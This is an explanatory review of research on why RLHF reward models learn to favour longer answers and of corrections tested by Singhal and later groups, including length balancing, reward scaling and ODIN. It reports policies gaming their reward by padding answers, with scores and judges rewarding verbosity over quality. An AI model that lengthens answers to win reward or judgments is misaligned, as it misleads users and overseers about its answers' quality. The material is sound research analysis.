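# Prasann Singhal on why reward models learn length and how to correct it

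## The study and the training process it examined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it to make assistants more helpful, but researchers have noticed since at least 2020 that it also makes models write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues asked why this happens and how much of the improvement credited to RLHF is due to length. They found that length explained most of the measured gain in two of their three settings and a large part of it in the third. They traced the effect mainly to the reward model, the component that scores answers during training.

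Earlier papers had mostly treated the longer answers as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues wanted to know whether training improved anything besides length. They did not assume that longer answers were worse, since people may have good reason to prefer a longer, more informative answer.

Prasann Singhal did this work as an undergraduate in computer science and linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin, where Greg Durrett advised him. His coauthors were Durrett, Tanya Goyal and Jiacheng Xu. According to Durrett's list of former students, Singhal's next step was the computer science PhD program at UC Berkeley, where he planned to work with Sewon Min and Jacob Steinhardt.

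The four posted the paper on 5 October 2023 and a revision on 10 July 2024, which the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted that year. The main experiments are the same in both, but the revision's wording is blunter. They first wrote that their findings did not necessarily invalidate the potential of RLHF, and in the revision they put the word "improvements" in quotation marks.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

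RLHF usually starts from an SFT model, a language model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It adds a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and two answers to it, one labeled as preferred (y⁺) and the other not (y⁻).

Pairs alone cannot guide further training, because the model will go on to write answers that nobody has compared. So developers first train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number, R(x, y). To connect these numbers to the labels, Singhal and colleagues used the standard choice, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

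P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(x, y₁)) gives σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

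Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

The loss on a pair is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and scores from different reward models are not comparable. For example, the SFT model's answers averaged −0.45 in one of the study's settings and 4.4 in another, but this does not indicate a difference in quality.

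The loss also doesn't account for why an answer was preferred. A reward model can lower it by using any property that distinguishes preferred answers from the others often enough, whether that property is accuracy or word count. The loss treats narrow and overwhelming preferences the same way. Chittepu and colleagues later tried to add information about preference strength by having annotators say which of two preferences was stronger.

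### PPO and the KL penalty

The next stage trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers. It begins as a copy of the SFT model. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for this job. It maximizes the score minus a charge:

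R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

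The KL penalty is used because a reward model only approximates human judgment. If the policy drifts too far while maximizing the score, people can find its answers worse even as the score rises. But the penalty measures only how much the policy changes, not what kind of change it makes. The objective therefore favors whatever raises the score most for a given amount of divergence, even if that means making answers longer.

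The study set λ to 0.04 and ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps, with 64 answers per step. Both the policy and the reward model started from Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. To fit the work onto two graphics processors, the study used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. Each PPO run took about 16 hours.

### Three sources of preferences

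All three datasets concern helpfulness, but their labels come from very different places.

| Setting | Task | Who or what supplied the label | Preference pairs | Mean answer length in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to general questions | Human annotators | 19,600 | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 tokens |
| RLCD | Conversation over several turns | Automatic generation | 40,000 | 45 tokens |

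Only WebGPT's labels come from people asked to compare the two answers. Stack labels the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD uses no judges. A language model wrote both answers to prompts from an Anthropic conversation dataset, but under different instructions. The prompt for the answer meant to lose might include "generate unhelpful outputs", for example. The label therefore records which instruction produced the answer.

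Using several datasets makes the study more convincing, since a quirk of human annotators could not explain a pattern that also appeared in RLCD. The evidence is still narrow, and Singhal and colleagues cautioned that the results might not hold for larger closed models or for companies with bigger and better preference data. They named Meta's Llama 2 as a possible exception.

They judged the finished policies by the reward model's own score and by a simulated win rate from an evaluation system called AlpacaFarm. For 500 held-out prompts in each setting, a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models including GPT-4, chose between the answers of two systems. PPO beat the SFT model 58% of the time on both WebGPT and Stack, and 63% of the time on RLCD.

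PPO's 58% win rate counts as success by the usual standard, but the judges may favor length too. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged this and gave more weight to their other measures. Judges with that bias could prefer an answer just because it was longer, so the win rate doesn't show whether PPO made the answers better or only longer.

### How much longer the answers became

Mean length rose in every setting:

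- WebGPT: from 100 tokens to 230
- Stack: from 203 to 257
- RLCD: from 59 to 94

The Stack figure is probably an underestimate, so Stack may not be the mildest case it appears to be. Singhal and his coauthors limited sampled answers to 256 tokens, so a mean of 257 implies that practically every Stack answer was cut off at the limit. Two of the three Stack examples they printed stop mid-sentence, and they remark that the Stack policy tended to write without end. WebGPT answers were limited to 156 tokens during training, yet the finished policy averaged 230 when allowed to write more.

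The printed examples show why it is hard to tell whether a longer answer is better. Asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and added a paragraph on why the other options fail. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO policy gave seven, with asides on medical conditions and the danger of falling. In a third example, someone asked about seeing nothing, not even black, through one closed eye. The long answer began by saying that the brain interprets the missing input as darkness, which contradicts the person's description.

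### Separating length from the rest of the reward

To get past examples, the authors asked how much of the rise in reward would survive if they compared only answers of similar length. They sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the SFT model's mean reward from the PPO policy's, and then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models:

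NRG = Σ (n_b / N) · (mean PPO reward in bucket b − mean SFT reward in bucket b)

where n_b is the number of answers in bucket b and N is the total. In the revision they call the result non-length reward gain, or NRG. The first version has the full table, under the name "weighted reward gain".

Suppose, for example, that short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, whichever model wrote them. The SFT model writes 80% short answers and averages 0.2, while the PPO policy writes 80% long answers and averages 0.8. Reward has risen by 0.6, but the two models score the same within each length bucket, so NRG is zero. If the PPO policy's answers also scored 0.3 higher than the SFT model's at every length, reward would rise by 0.9 and NRG would be 0.3, a third of the total gain.

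A bucket allows no comparison if it holds answers from only one of the models. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after standard PPO barely overlap, so the calculation relies on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained a second set of policies with λ raised to 0.12, reasoning that a policy closer to the SFT model should also stay closer to it in length.

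| Setting | λ | Total reward gain | NRG | NRG as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| WebGPT | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| Stack | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| RLCD | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 19.1% |

WebGPT is the most extreme case. Under standard PPO, almost none of its gain remains once length is held roughly fixed. The higher penalty raised the remaining share to 15.1% because the total gain shrank to a quarter of its former size, while NRG itself hardly moved, from 0.02 to 0.03. On RLCD, the higher penalty lowered the share. The penalty did not reliably turn the policy toward qualities other than length.

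On Stack, by contrast, more than half of the gain survived in both runs. The authors offer two explanations. Technical questions may require qualities that length cannot supply. Also, the SFT model's answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to raise the score by writing more. If the limit matters much, the 53.4% figure makes the Stack reward model look better than it is. The second run is also a weaker check on Stack than on WebGPT. With λ at 0.12, mean length fell to 120 tokens on WebGPT, near the SFT model's 100, but on Stack it was still 250, compared with the SFT model's 203.

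The percentages are rough shares. Average rewards that Singhal and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper imply total gains for standard PPO of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, rather than 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. The difference is larger for the high-penalty run on Stack, at 0.25 against 0.67. The figures might differ because they come from different samples of answers. These discrepancies are too small to explain the contrast between WebGPT and Stack, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two runs.

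NRG also cannot show why longer answers score higher. A longer answer often contains more information, so a reward model that rewarded information would produce some of the same pattern. The buckets do show how reward differed with length. The 2023 version reports that an answer 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than PPO had added at a fixed length. On WebGPT, the link between length and score was already strong among the SFT model's answers, before PPO.

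## How a reward model comes to score length

In all three of the study's datasets, the labels favor the longer answer more often than not, but not by a wide margin. If they favored it strongly, a reward model would naturally learn to score length. Singhal and colleagues measured this preference with the length heuristic, a rule that always picks the longer answer of a pair. The rule would be right half the time if length had nothing to do with preference.

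The scores followed length much more closely than the labels did. For each prompt, the authors sampled eight answers, computed the Pearson correlation between their length and reward, and then averaged it over prompts. This length correlation is 1 if reward rises in a straight line with length, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

| Setting | Accuracy of the length heuristic | Accuracy of the reward model | Length correlation |
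|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. The imbalance in the data therefore can't fully explain the correlation, as the 2023 version of the paper acknowledges.

On held-out pairs, the WebGPT reward model beat the length heuristic's accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 on Stack and 16.9 on RLCD. The WebGPT model learned the least beyond the heuristic and also followed length most closely. The relationship is loose, since RLCD's model beat the heuristic by more than Stack's did but also had a higher correlation with length.

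Even the accuracy above 50% may come partly from length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used conversation data from Anthropic in which the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of test pairs. A model that always ranked the longer answer higher would therefore be 58% accurate. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer and for the rest.

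### How a weak signal can dominate the score

A simplified calculation shows how a slight imbalance can lead to a high correlation. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose a reward model could see only which of two WebGPT answers was longer. All it could learn is a single number d, the gap between the longer answer's score and the shorter one's. Its average loss would be

−0.557 · log σ(d) − 0.443 · log σ(−d)

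The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.557, so d = ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.39 for Stack and 0.54 for RLCD. A gap of 0.23 is small, and learning it lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.687.

But a correlation does not depend on the absolute size of the gap. It depends on how much length contributes compared with everything else in the score. Suppose the score is the sum of a part that rises in a straight line with length and a part that has nothing to do with length. If their standard deviations are s_L and s_E, then

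length correlation = s_L / √(s_L² + s_E²)

A correlation of 0.72 means that s_E is about 0.96 times s_L, so everything else the model learned moves the score about as much as length does. If everything else moved the score three times as much as length, the correlation would be 0.32 with the same preference for length. A reward model that has learned little else can therefore rank answers largely by length even if its preference for length isn't strong.

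Real reward models can detect how much longer an answer is, and longer answers often contain more information, so the two parts of the score are not independent. In an RLCD training pair, a model wrote one answer under instructions to be unhelpful, while the eight sampled answers all come from one model doing the same task. The sampled answers probably differ less in quality, so length accounts for more of the variation in their scores. This may explain how the RLCD reward model got 80% of pairs right and still had a length correlation of 0.67.

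The relation between length and reward is also sometimes curved. In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained, reward rose steadily with length among short answers and leveled off among longer ones, in some cases dipping slightly among the longest. A Pearson correlation can understate a relation of this shape.

### Training confidence and the easy pairs

To find out why the reward models learned so little else, Singhal and colleagues followed individual preference pairs through training. They used dataset cartography, a method Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 to find which examples a model learns easily. They trained each reward model for five epochs, or passes through the data, although the models they used for PPO had only one or two. At each epoch, they subtracted the other answer's score from the preferred answer's score. They discarded the first epoch as too noisy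 and averaged the differences from the remaining four to get the pair's training confidence. This is positive if the model tends to score the preferred answer higher, negative if it tends to score it lower, and near zero if it hardly distinguishes the two.

Most pairs stayed near zero and barely moved between epochs. The models were training on these pairs, so even repeated exposure taught them little about most of the data.

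The authors then grouped the pairs by training confidence and found that the length heuristic's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. When the model was confidently right, the preferred answer was overwhelmingly the longer one. In most of its confident mistakes, the model scored the longer answer higher although the shorter one was preferred. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length reward gain (NRG).

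From this they inferred that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs has an outsized influence on the reward model. The loss makes this plausible at the start of training, because every pair whose two scores are equal pushes them apart with the same force. If people prefer answers for many unrelated reasons, most of those pushes strengthen different features and no single feature gains much. By contrast, 557 of every 1,000 WebGPT pairs push length in one direction and 443 push it in the other.

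Later in training, the same loss reduces the influence of the easy pairs. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.12 once the preferred answer leads by two points, but 0.88 for a pair that the model gets wrong by two points. The confident errors therefore have the most influence, and they train the model to rely less on length. The model still got these pairs wrong over several epochs, which suggests that it had found no better feature for telling the answers apart.

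The confidence plots are also only correlational. Any reward model that favors longer answers, for whatever reason, will tend to be confidently right when the longer answer is preferred and confidently wrong when the shorter one is. The plots confirm that scores follow length on the training data, but they can't show that the easy pairs caused this, because a pair counts as easy only because of the model's own scores.

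Removing pairs and retraining is a better test, and the paper's appendix has two such results for RLCD. When Singhal and coauthors removed the central, low-confidence pairs, the plot of the remaining pairs kept its shape, which they took as a sign that this small remainder is enough by itself to teach a strong length correlation. When they instead removed the easy pairs, confidence clustered around zero, much as it had on WebGPT, and they concluded that the removal had made the problem worse.

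The second result counts against the idea that easy pairs cause the bias, since removing them should have weakened it. It fits better with another suggestion in the appendix, that a model relies on length when it can't find clearer features. On Stack and RLCD, the model tended to end up ranking correctly the pairs on which its confidence changed most during training. WebGPT showed little of this. But the evidence from both removals is the shape of a plot for a single dataset, which is weak grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

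Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, pointed out that such plots measure confidence, not memorization, and ran a more direct test. They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them and missing from five. For each pair, they then compared the probability of the correct label under the models trained on that pair with its probability under the models that weren't. A large difference means a model had to memorize the pair to get it right. Their data were two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers, and their main reward model started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

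Much of the models' memorization was of pairs for which people had a strong preference. The stronger the preference, the better the models did on training pairs, but its strength made little difference on unseen pairs except at the extremes.

Widening the score gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the loss. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would get such obvious cases right without having seen them. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple features such as length. This matters because PPO depends on the reward model's scores for unseen answers.

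These results support the view that easy pairs have too much influence on what a reward model learns, but not the idea that reward models generally fail to learn from most of their data. In both collections, the models assigned a high probability to the correct label for most pairs, even when trained without those pairs.

### Harmlessness, model size and DPO

Singhal and colleagues also checked whether their findings extended beyond helpfulness, 7B models and PPO.

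For the first check, they trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data. It reached 68% accuracy, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, so it slightly favored shorter answers. This may be because short refusals are often harmless. PPO with this reward model did not make answers longer, although they eventually looked strange in other ways. This is good evidence that PPO does not lengthen answers by itself and that whether length goes up or down depends on the reward model.

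The second check replaced Llama-7B with Llama-2 13B, a larger and newer model, as the starting point for the reward models. Accuracy improved only slightly, and Singhal and coauthors concluded that model size was not the main bottleneck. They reported only accuracy for this test, so it is unclear whether the larger models relied less on length.

The third check used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with

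β · log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π is the policy and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if the policy makes it more probable than the SFT model does.

| Setting | SFT length | Length after DPO | Length after PPO | Accuracy of DPO's implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 | 57% |
| Stack | 203 | 248 | 257 | 62% |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 | 78% |

DPO lengthened answers in every setting, though less than PPO did. On WebGPT its implied score was barely more accurate than the length heuristic. Answers can therefore grow longer without a separate reward model. DPO and PPO share the preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, so these are the more likely source.

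### Whether the data must favor longer answers

On RLCD, balancing the data by length still left a strong correlation between reward and length. Later work on a different dataset also suggests that a reward model can learn to favor length without an obvious imbalance in its training data.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on Skywork-Preference-80K-v0.2, a widely used public collection of preference pairs. They describe the data as having no explicit preference for length, and the preferred answers are shorter on average than the others (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark.

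That average is not conclusive, because a few very long losing answers could raise it even if the longer answer won most pairs, and Li and his coauthors do not report the length heuristic's accuracy. Their reward model also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on human preferences, so the reward model may have inherited a bias toward length. They measured the correlation across a benchmark, so 0.533 is not directly comparable with the earlier figures for eight answers to one prompt.

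Their correction adds a small classifier that predicts, from the reward model's internal representation of a pair, whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Training penalizes the reward model for making this easy to predict. The correlation fell to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods they compared but still most of the original figure. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate.

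Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from content more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using reward models trained with the same Skywork data. They asked GPT-4o to lengthen answers to 100 questions without changing anything else, and then to shorten the results again. Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Rewriting can never change length alone, and 100 questions is a small sample. But the gap between models and people is large, and it is hard to explain by the longer answers being more informative.

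If an imbalance is not necessary, it may not be sufficient either. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They fine-tuned three Llama models on nine such datasets, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked as good or bad. These are some of the average accuracies, with the 10% condition first:

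| Misleading pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: the preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

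Irrelevant words and dates did little damage even at 90%, but teaching models not to answer did a lot. This fits the idea that a model relies on a shallow feature mainly when it has little else to learn from, since correct arithmetic gives it a clear alternative. The connection to length is indirect, because the experiment did not vary length or train a separate reward model. It also measured whether the final answers were correct, so a model could have learned to add dates without losing accuracy.

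The preference for length can be weaker, or even reversed, in newer reward models. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports scores for five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, and the longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer, and then with a padded version of the correct answer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones picked it less often, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had trained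 these newer models with data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the curation overcorrected.

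## The corrections tested and how far each one worked

If answers grow longer because of what the reward model learns, changing its training data should help more than changing PPO. Singhal and colleagues tested three changes to the preference pairs and four to PPO, and none of the seven worked in all three settings. The data changes gave the best results but were also the least consistent.

### Three changes to the preference pairs

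Length balancing removes pairs until length no longer predicts which answer is preferred. The authors grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in bins of 10 tokens. If pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered those whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they would discard pairs from the larger group until the two counts matched.

Confidence-based truncation drops training pairs rather than shortening answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on all the pairs, computed each pair's training confidence, and trained a new reward model on about half of them. It is not entirely clear which half they kept, because the 2023 version describes it as a central subset and the revision as low-confidence examples. The two descriptions agree if "low" means close to zero, but not if it means negative. The printed condition does not settle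 this, because it requires a confidence below one threshold and above a higher one, which is impossible.

Random pairing adds 25% more pairs to the training data. Each new pair labels the losing answer from an existing pair as preferred over a winning answer to a different prompt. This is meant to teach the reward model to value relevance over style. It may also counteract the length bias directly, since the winning answers, which tend to be longer, are now the rejected ones. Adding 50% more pairs gave similar results.

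In the table below, a win rate of 50% means a tie with standard PPO.

| Setting | Change to the pairs | Accuracy | Length correlation | Final length | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | not run | not run |
| WebGPT | Truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| WebGPT | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
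| Stack | None | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balancing | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| Stack | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | None | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balancing | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncation | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |
| RLCD | Random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

### Why the results differ between settings

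On Stack, balancing worked as intended. The length correlation nearly disappeared, and the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. They still won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. If the judges favor length, these answers won despite being at a disadvantage, which makes this the most convincing success among the seven corrections. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack has features other than length that are easy to learn.

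Nearly all of standard PPO's answers on Stack hit the token limit, so some of the 57% win rate may come simply from answers that finish. But random pairing won 58% with answers that hit the same limit, so better endings cannot explain every gain on Stack.

After balancing, the WebGPT reward model was right 52.6% of the time, close to chance, and Singhal and his coauthors did not use it for PPO. The standard WebGPT model had learned little beyond length, so not much was left once length stopped helping.

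The RLCD result is puzzling because the balanced data no longer favored longer answers, yet the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. One possible reason is that balancing evens out the counts but doesn't remove the qualities that make answers longer, so a model that learns to reward detail, for example, will still tend to score longer answers higher. The 10-token bins are also coarse for a dataset whose answers average 45 tokens.

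Random pairing was the only change that never lowered accuracy, and it reduced the correlation between reward and length in every setting. But on RLCD, the policy's outputs were longer than with standard PPO (112 tokens versus 94), and it won only 44% of comparisons.

The correlation between length and reward is a poor guide to how long answers will become. On WebGPT, truncation and random pairing produced reward models with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35, but the final answers averaged 141 and 139 tokens. The correlation can fall because length adds less to the score or because other features add more. If other features add more, a longer answer still gains as much reward as before, so PPO still pushes answers to be longer.

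Truncation did worst overall. It lowered accuracy in every setting, and on Stack the new reward model was no more accurate than the length heuristic. According to the 2023 version, other ways of choosing the subset made no notable difference.

### Two confounds in the accuracy figures

Balancing shrinks the training set, so some of the lost accuracy could come from having fewer examples. The study has no comparison that removes the same number of pairs at random. If the length heuristic is right on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and wrong on 44.3%, balancing removes at least 11.4% of them. The minimum is 19.2% for Stack and 26.2% for RLCD. The smaller training set is probably not the main reason for the lost accuracy on WebGPT, since truncation removed about half the pairs and accuracy stayed at 58.8%.

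The test pairs favor longer answers too, so a reward model can lose accuracy just because it stops using length.

Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between length and reward, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that curve. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 59% to 67% on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter and fell from 80% to 71% on pairs where it was longer, so the corrected model was almost equally good at both. These changes largely offset each other in the overall accuracy, which fell from 70.8% to 69.0%.

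Singhal and colleagues did not split their accuracy figures this way, so the table may make balancing look worse than it was. The Stack results also suggest this, since the balanced reward model scored 8.1 points lower on the test pairs but trained a policy that the judges preferred.

### Four changes to PPO

The other four corrections keep the standard reward model and change how PPO uses it.

- **Higher KL penalty.** The authors raised λ to 0.12. Larger values prevented training from converging.
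- **Omitting long outputs.** When an answer exceeded a limit, they replaced it with another answer drawn at random from the batch, so that PPO never reinforced the long one. The limits were 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD.
- **Length penalty.** They changed the reward to R′ = R + (1 − len/N)σ. Here σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, and N is roughly the SFT model's mean length (100, 200 and 50 tokens). An answer of N tokens keeps its score, one twice as long loses σ, and one half as long gains σ/2.
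- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a moving average of the mean reward, μ, and divided by σ, which gives R′ = (R − μ)/σ. Earlier work had used this to steady training.

The 2023 version omits the reward term R from the length penalty formula, which would make the reward depend only on length. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty on the reward and the revision includes R.

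Reward scaling doesn't use length, but it can act much like a change in the KL penalty. Singhal and coauthors found that σ stayed fairly constant during training. If σ is constant, maximizing (R − μ)/σ − λD_KL is the same as maximizing R − λσD_KL, because subtracting μ and multiplying everything by σ does not change which policy is best. Scaling then multiplies the weight of the KL penalty by σ. The match is not exact in practice, because PPO can also be sensitive to the size of rewards in other ways.

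| Setting | Training | Length | Reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | SFT model only | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| WebGPT | Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Higher KL penalty | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| WebGPT | Omitting long outputs | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |
| WebGPT | Reward scaling | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Stack | SFT model only | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| Stack | Standard PPO | 257 | 0.74 | 50% |
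| Stack | Higher KL penalty | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Stack | Reward scaling | 249 | 0.40 | 46% |
| RLCD | SFT model only | 59 | 4.4 | 37% |
| RLCD | Standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
| RLCD | Higher KL penalty | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |
| RLCD | Length penalty | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |
| RLCD | Reward scaling | 82 | 5.00 | 41% |

The missing rows are runs that failed to converge, meaning reward did not rise during training. The length penalty converged only on RLCD, and omission converged only on WebGPT. In every run that converged, answers were longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than standard PPO's.

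For someone who wants shorter answers, the most useful result is reward scaling on WebGPT, which cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. Its 49% win rate against standard PPO was not significantly different from a tie, and it kept 57% of standard PPO's reward gain with 22% of the added length. On Stack and RLCD, every correction to PPO lost to standard PPO by a statistically significant margin. On RLCD, the higher KL penalty also failed to shorten answers.

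### What the failed runs show

Singhal and colleagues took the failures as a sign that PPO relies heavily on length and may find little else to improve when longer outputs don't earn more reward. They tried several variants, such as a penalty that starts only past a threshold, but these failed in similar ways.

The failures may also be due to the corrections' settings. On Stack, the omission limit was only 21 tokens above the SFT model's mean length, so it probably excluded many ordinary answers.

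The size of the length penalty is open to a similar objection. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, pointed out that removing the correlation with length requires taking account of how reward and length vary together, which keeps changing during training. Suppose the penalty subtracts a·len from the reward. The linear relation with length disappears only if

a = ρ · σ_R / σ_L

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and σ_R and σ_L are their standard deviations. The 2023 penalty in effect uses a = σ_R/N. The two are equal only when σ_L = ρN, which for WebGPT's correlation of 0.72 means a standard deviation of 72 tokens. If lengths vary less than that, the penalty leaves some of the reward for length in place. If they vary more, it overshoots and rewards short answers. Chen and colleagues used a constant that they could tune, and this version did improve the balance between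 length and quality.

For the runs that converged, Singhal and colleagues also checked whether PPO had begun to improve features other than length. They plotted reward against length for each correction and found that length still accounted for a similar share of the gain. The corrections mostly reduced how much PPO lengthened outputs, without leading it to improve much else. This evidence rests partly on visual comparison of the plots, though, and on WebGPT the share of the gain not due to length did rise under the higher KL penalty.

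The 2023 version concluded that changing the preference data was more promising than changing PPO. The win rates support this only on Stack, where balancing and random pairing produced the only policies that beat standard PPO.

### ODIN: separating length inside the reward model

Later researchers continued to work at each of these stages. *ODIN*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, changes the reward model itself. It adds a second output, or head, so that the model gives each answer a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, as in ordinary training. An additional loss pushes the scores apart:

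|ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len)

This term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same features. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN with Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and about 22,000 human preference examples. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while the reward model's accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Because GPT-4, their judge, favors longer answers, they compared policies at similar average lengths. ODIN's policies did better than the alternatives at lengths of 210 tokens and above. Eight college students also preferred them in a smaller sample.

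The reward model still favored longer answers even when the correlation between score and length was near zero. It was right on 82.4% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one (up from 39.3%). This is possibly because training measured the correlation across answers to many different prompts, so the longer of two answers to the same prompt could still tend to score higher.

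Other groups have had mixed results with ODIN. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on the two kinds of pairs was almost the same as the standard model's. But when they used it to pick the best of eight answers, mean length fell from 170 tokens to 123. Zhao's group and the next one were each comparing ODIN with a method of their own.

### Counterfactual training pairs

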